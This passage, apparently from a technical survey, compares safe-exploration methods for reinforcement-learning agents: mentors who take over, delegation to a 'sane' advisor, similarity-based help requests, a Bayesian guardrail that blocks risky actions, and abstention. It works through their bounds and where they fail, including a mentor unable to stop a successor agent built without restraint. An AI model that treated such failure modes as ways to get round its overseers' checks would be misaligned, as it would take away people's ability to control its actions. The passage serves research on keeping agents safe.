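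Values here are averages per step. If the agent assigns probability q to receiving a reward of −L at every step forever, and can earn at most 1 per step otherwise, its value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. This bound falls to −1 when q is 2/(L + 1), which is 0.2% for L = 999. Raising L therefore has much the same effect as moving β closer to 1, because both make the agent respond to less probable disasters.

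Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps, out of the first $T$, at which the agent is noticeably worse than its best mentor grows slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, that is about 10,000 of the first million steps. Cohen and Hutter did not prove such a rate.

The safety result no longer depends on the prior probability of the true world. If L is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, the agent never causes E before a mentor does. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and C is a constant that nobody has calculated. A designer can at least reason about K(E) without knowing the true world, but every extra bit doubles L, and the bound on the expected number of safety interventions grows in proportion to L:

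$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\log\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

For an event of 20 bits, with C = 0, γ = 0.95 and a true world of 100 bits, this bound allows about 1.5 billion interventions. The real number may be far lower, but the bound does little to show that the mentor's workload would be manageable. Ebtekar and Cohen list other problems. Nobody can compute the agent exactly, and a mentor who takes over may be unable to stop a successor that the agent has already built without the same restraint. The agent also can't outperform its mentors if doing so would itself be a simple new event.

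### Learning from what an advisor does

Kosoy's agent can do better than its advisor, and she gives explicit rates. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis pairs a transition model with a policy for the advisor. She assumes the advisor is "sane", meaning it never takes an action that destroys long-run value and, in every state, takes an optimal action with at least some small probability.

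The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, the action must be safe and the agent takes it. If not, the agent delegates the choice to the advisor, watches what the advisor does and updates its beliefs. It also drops hypotheses that have become very improbable.

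An agent can learn more from watching a sane advisor act once than from any number of ventures without a fall. In stay or venture, any positive chance of falling eventually destroys all future reward, so a sane advisor ventures only if that chance is zero. A single venture by the advisor would therefore mean that the chance is zero, whereas 56 ventures without a fall would only put an upper limit of about 5% on it. The extra information comes entirely from the assumption that the advisor is sane. If a real expert ventured after misjudging the risk, the agent would wrongly conclude that there was none.

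The share of reward the agent loses shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. A planning horizon 16 times longer therefore halves the share lost and doubles the number of delegations. However, the bound on the loss grows with the length of the list, nearly tripling when the list doubles.

Plaut and colleagues replace the list with a measure of similarity between states. Their agent asks for help unless the mentor has already taken the proposed action in a sufficiently similar state. They assume that what is safe in one state is nearly as safe in a similar one, and that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Unlike Cohen and Hutter, they compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place but acts separately, so the full loss from falling into a trap counts against the agent.

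In n dimensions, both the regret and the number of questions grow at a rate of about

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

For one dimension and a million steps, this is about 32,000 questions, ignoring constants. For ten dimensions it is over 500,000, or about one question every two steps. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. One reason is that it needs to measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation.

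### Blocking actions and abstaining

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) separate caution from planning. One system proposes actions, and a guardrail rejects those that might be too dangerous. For each action, the guardrail uses the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory of the world assigns.

A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. With the five probabilities from before, this ratio is 10/95 ≈ 0.105 for the third theory and 4/99 ≈ 0.040 for the fourth, so α = 0.1 keeps three theories and α = 0.03 keeps four. If α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the true theory stays in the plausible set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the true chance of harm is never above the guardrail's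 estimate. As with β, the right value of α depends on a prior probability that the designer doesn't know. For independent data, a simpler bound uses just the theory with the highest product of current probability and predicted harm, but it holds only after some unknown number of observations.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game with ten actions and up to 25 rounds. An action's reward depended on ten hidden yes-or-no features, and too high a reward caused an explosion that ended the game, which imitated a conflict between profit and safety. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. There were few explosions when α was close to 0, but also little reward, because the guardrail rejected almost every action. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions. The true theory's prior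 probability was 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.005%, which is presumably well inside the range where the agent can do almost nothing.

Even an accurate limit on each action's risk can be too weak for a long task. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 rounds is 93%. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to reduce unnecessary rejections of actions, and suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

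Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain. On each round, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, which earns 0 and reveals nothing, or follows an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but may lose any amount. The policy does well in a familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance from that situation.

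Under this last assumption, the agent can receive warnings that it survives, which it cannot in the stay-or-venture problem. Suppose the policy earns 0.5 in the familiar situation and its reward can change by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. Trying the policy in a situation 15 units away can then lose at most 1 on average, and the result is evidence about nearby situations. The algorithm explores inside a region that is larger for longer tasks, and stops using the policy where the evidence shows harm. If situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the algorithm's average regret per round goes to zero, though the regret bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

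Liaw and Plaut also show that such caution is necessary when situations can be so unfamiliar that their average distance from the familiar one is infinite, because an agent that always tries the policy on the first round can then have infinite expected regret. Caution fails if every situation is very far from the familiar one, since no safe experiment exists and no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero.

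Each method depends on something that the agent's own data can't supply:

| Method | What comes from outside the data | What can happen if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jaksch and colleagues | every state is reachable from every other | the agent explores its way into a trap |
| Cohen and Hutter | a prior, a mentor and β | a disaster model drops out of the set |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | a prior, mentors and L | the agent causes a disaster that L was too small to deter |
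| Kosoy | a finite list of hypotheses and a sane advisor | the agent copies the advisor's fatal mistake |
| Plaut and colleagues | a mentor and a measure of similarity | the agent applies advice where it doesn't hold |
| Bengio and colleagues | a prior and a definition of harm | the guardrail underestimates the danger |
| Liaw and Plaut | a safe way to abstain, a policy that works in familiar situations, and a limit on how fast rewards change | a small step into the unfamiliar is catastrophic |

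The rule of three also applies to mentors. An operator who has worked for 1,000 days without an accident has shown, with 95% confidence, only that the daily risk is below 0.3%. At 0.3% a day, the chance of at least one accident within a year is about two in three.
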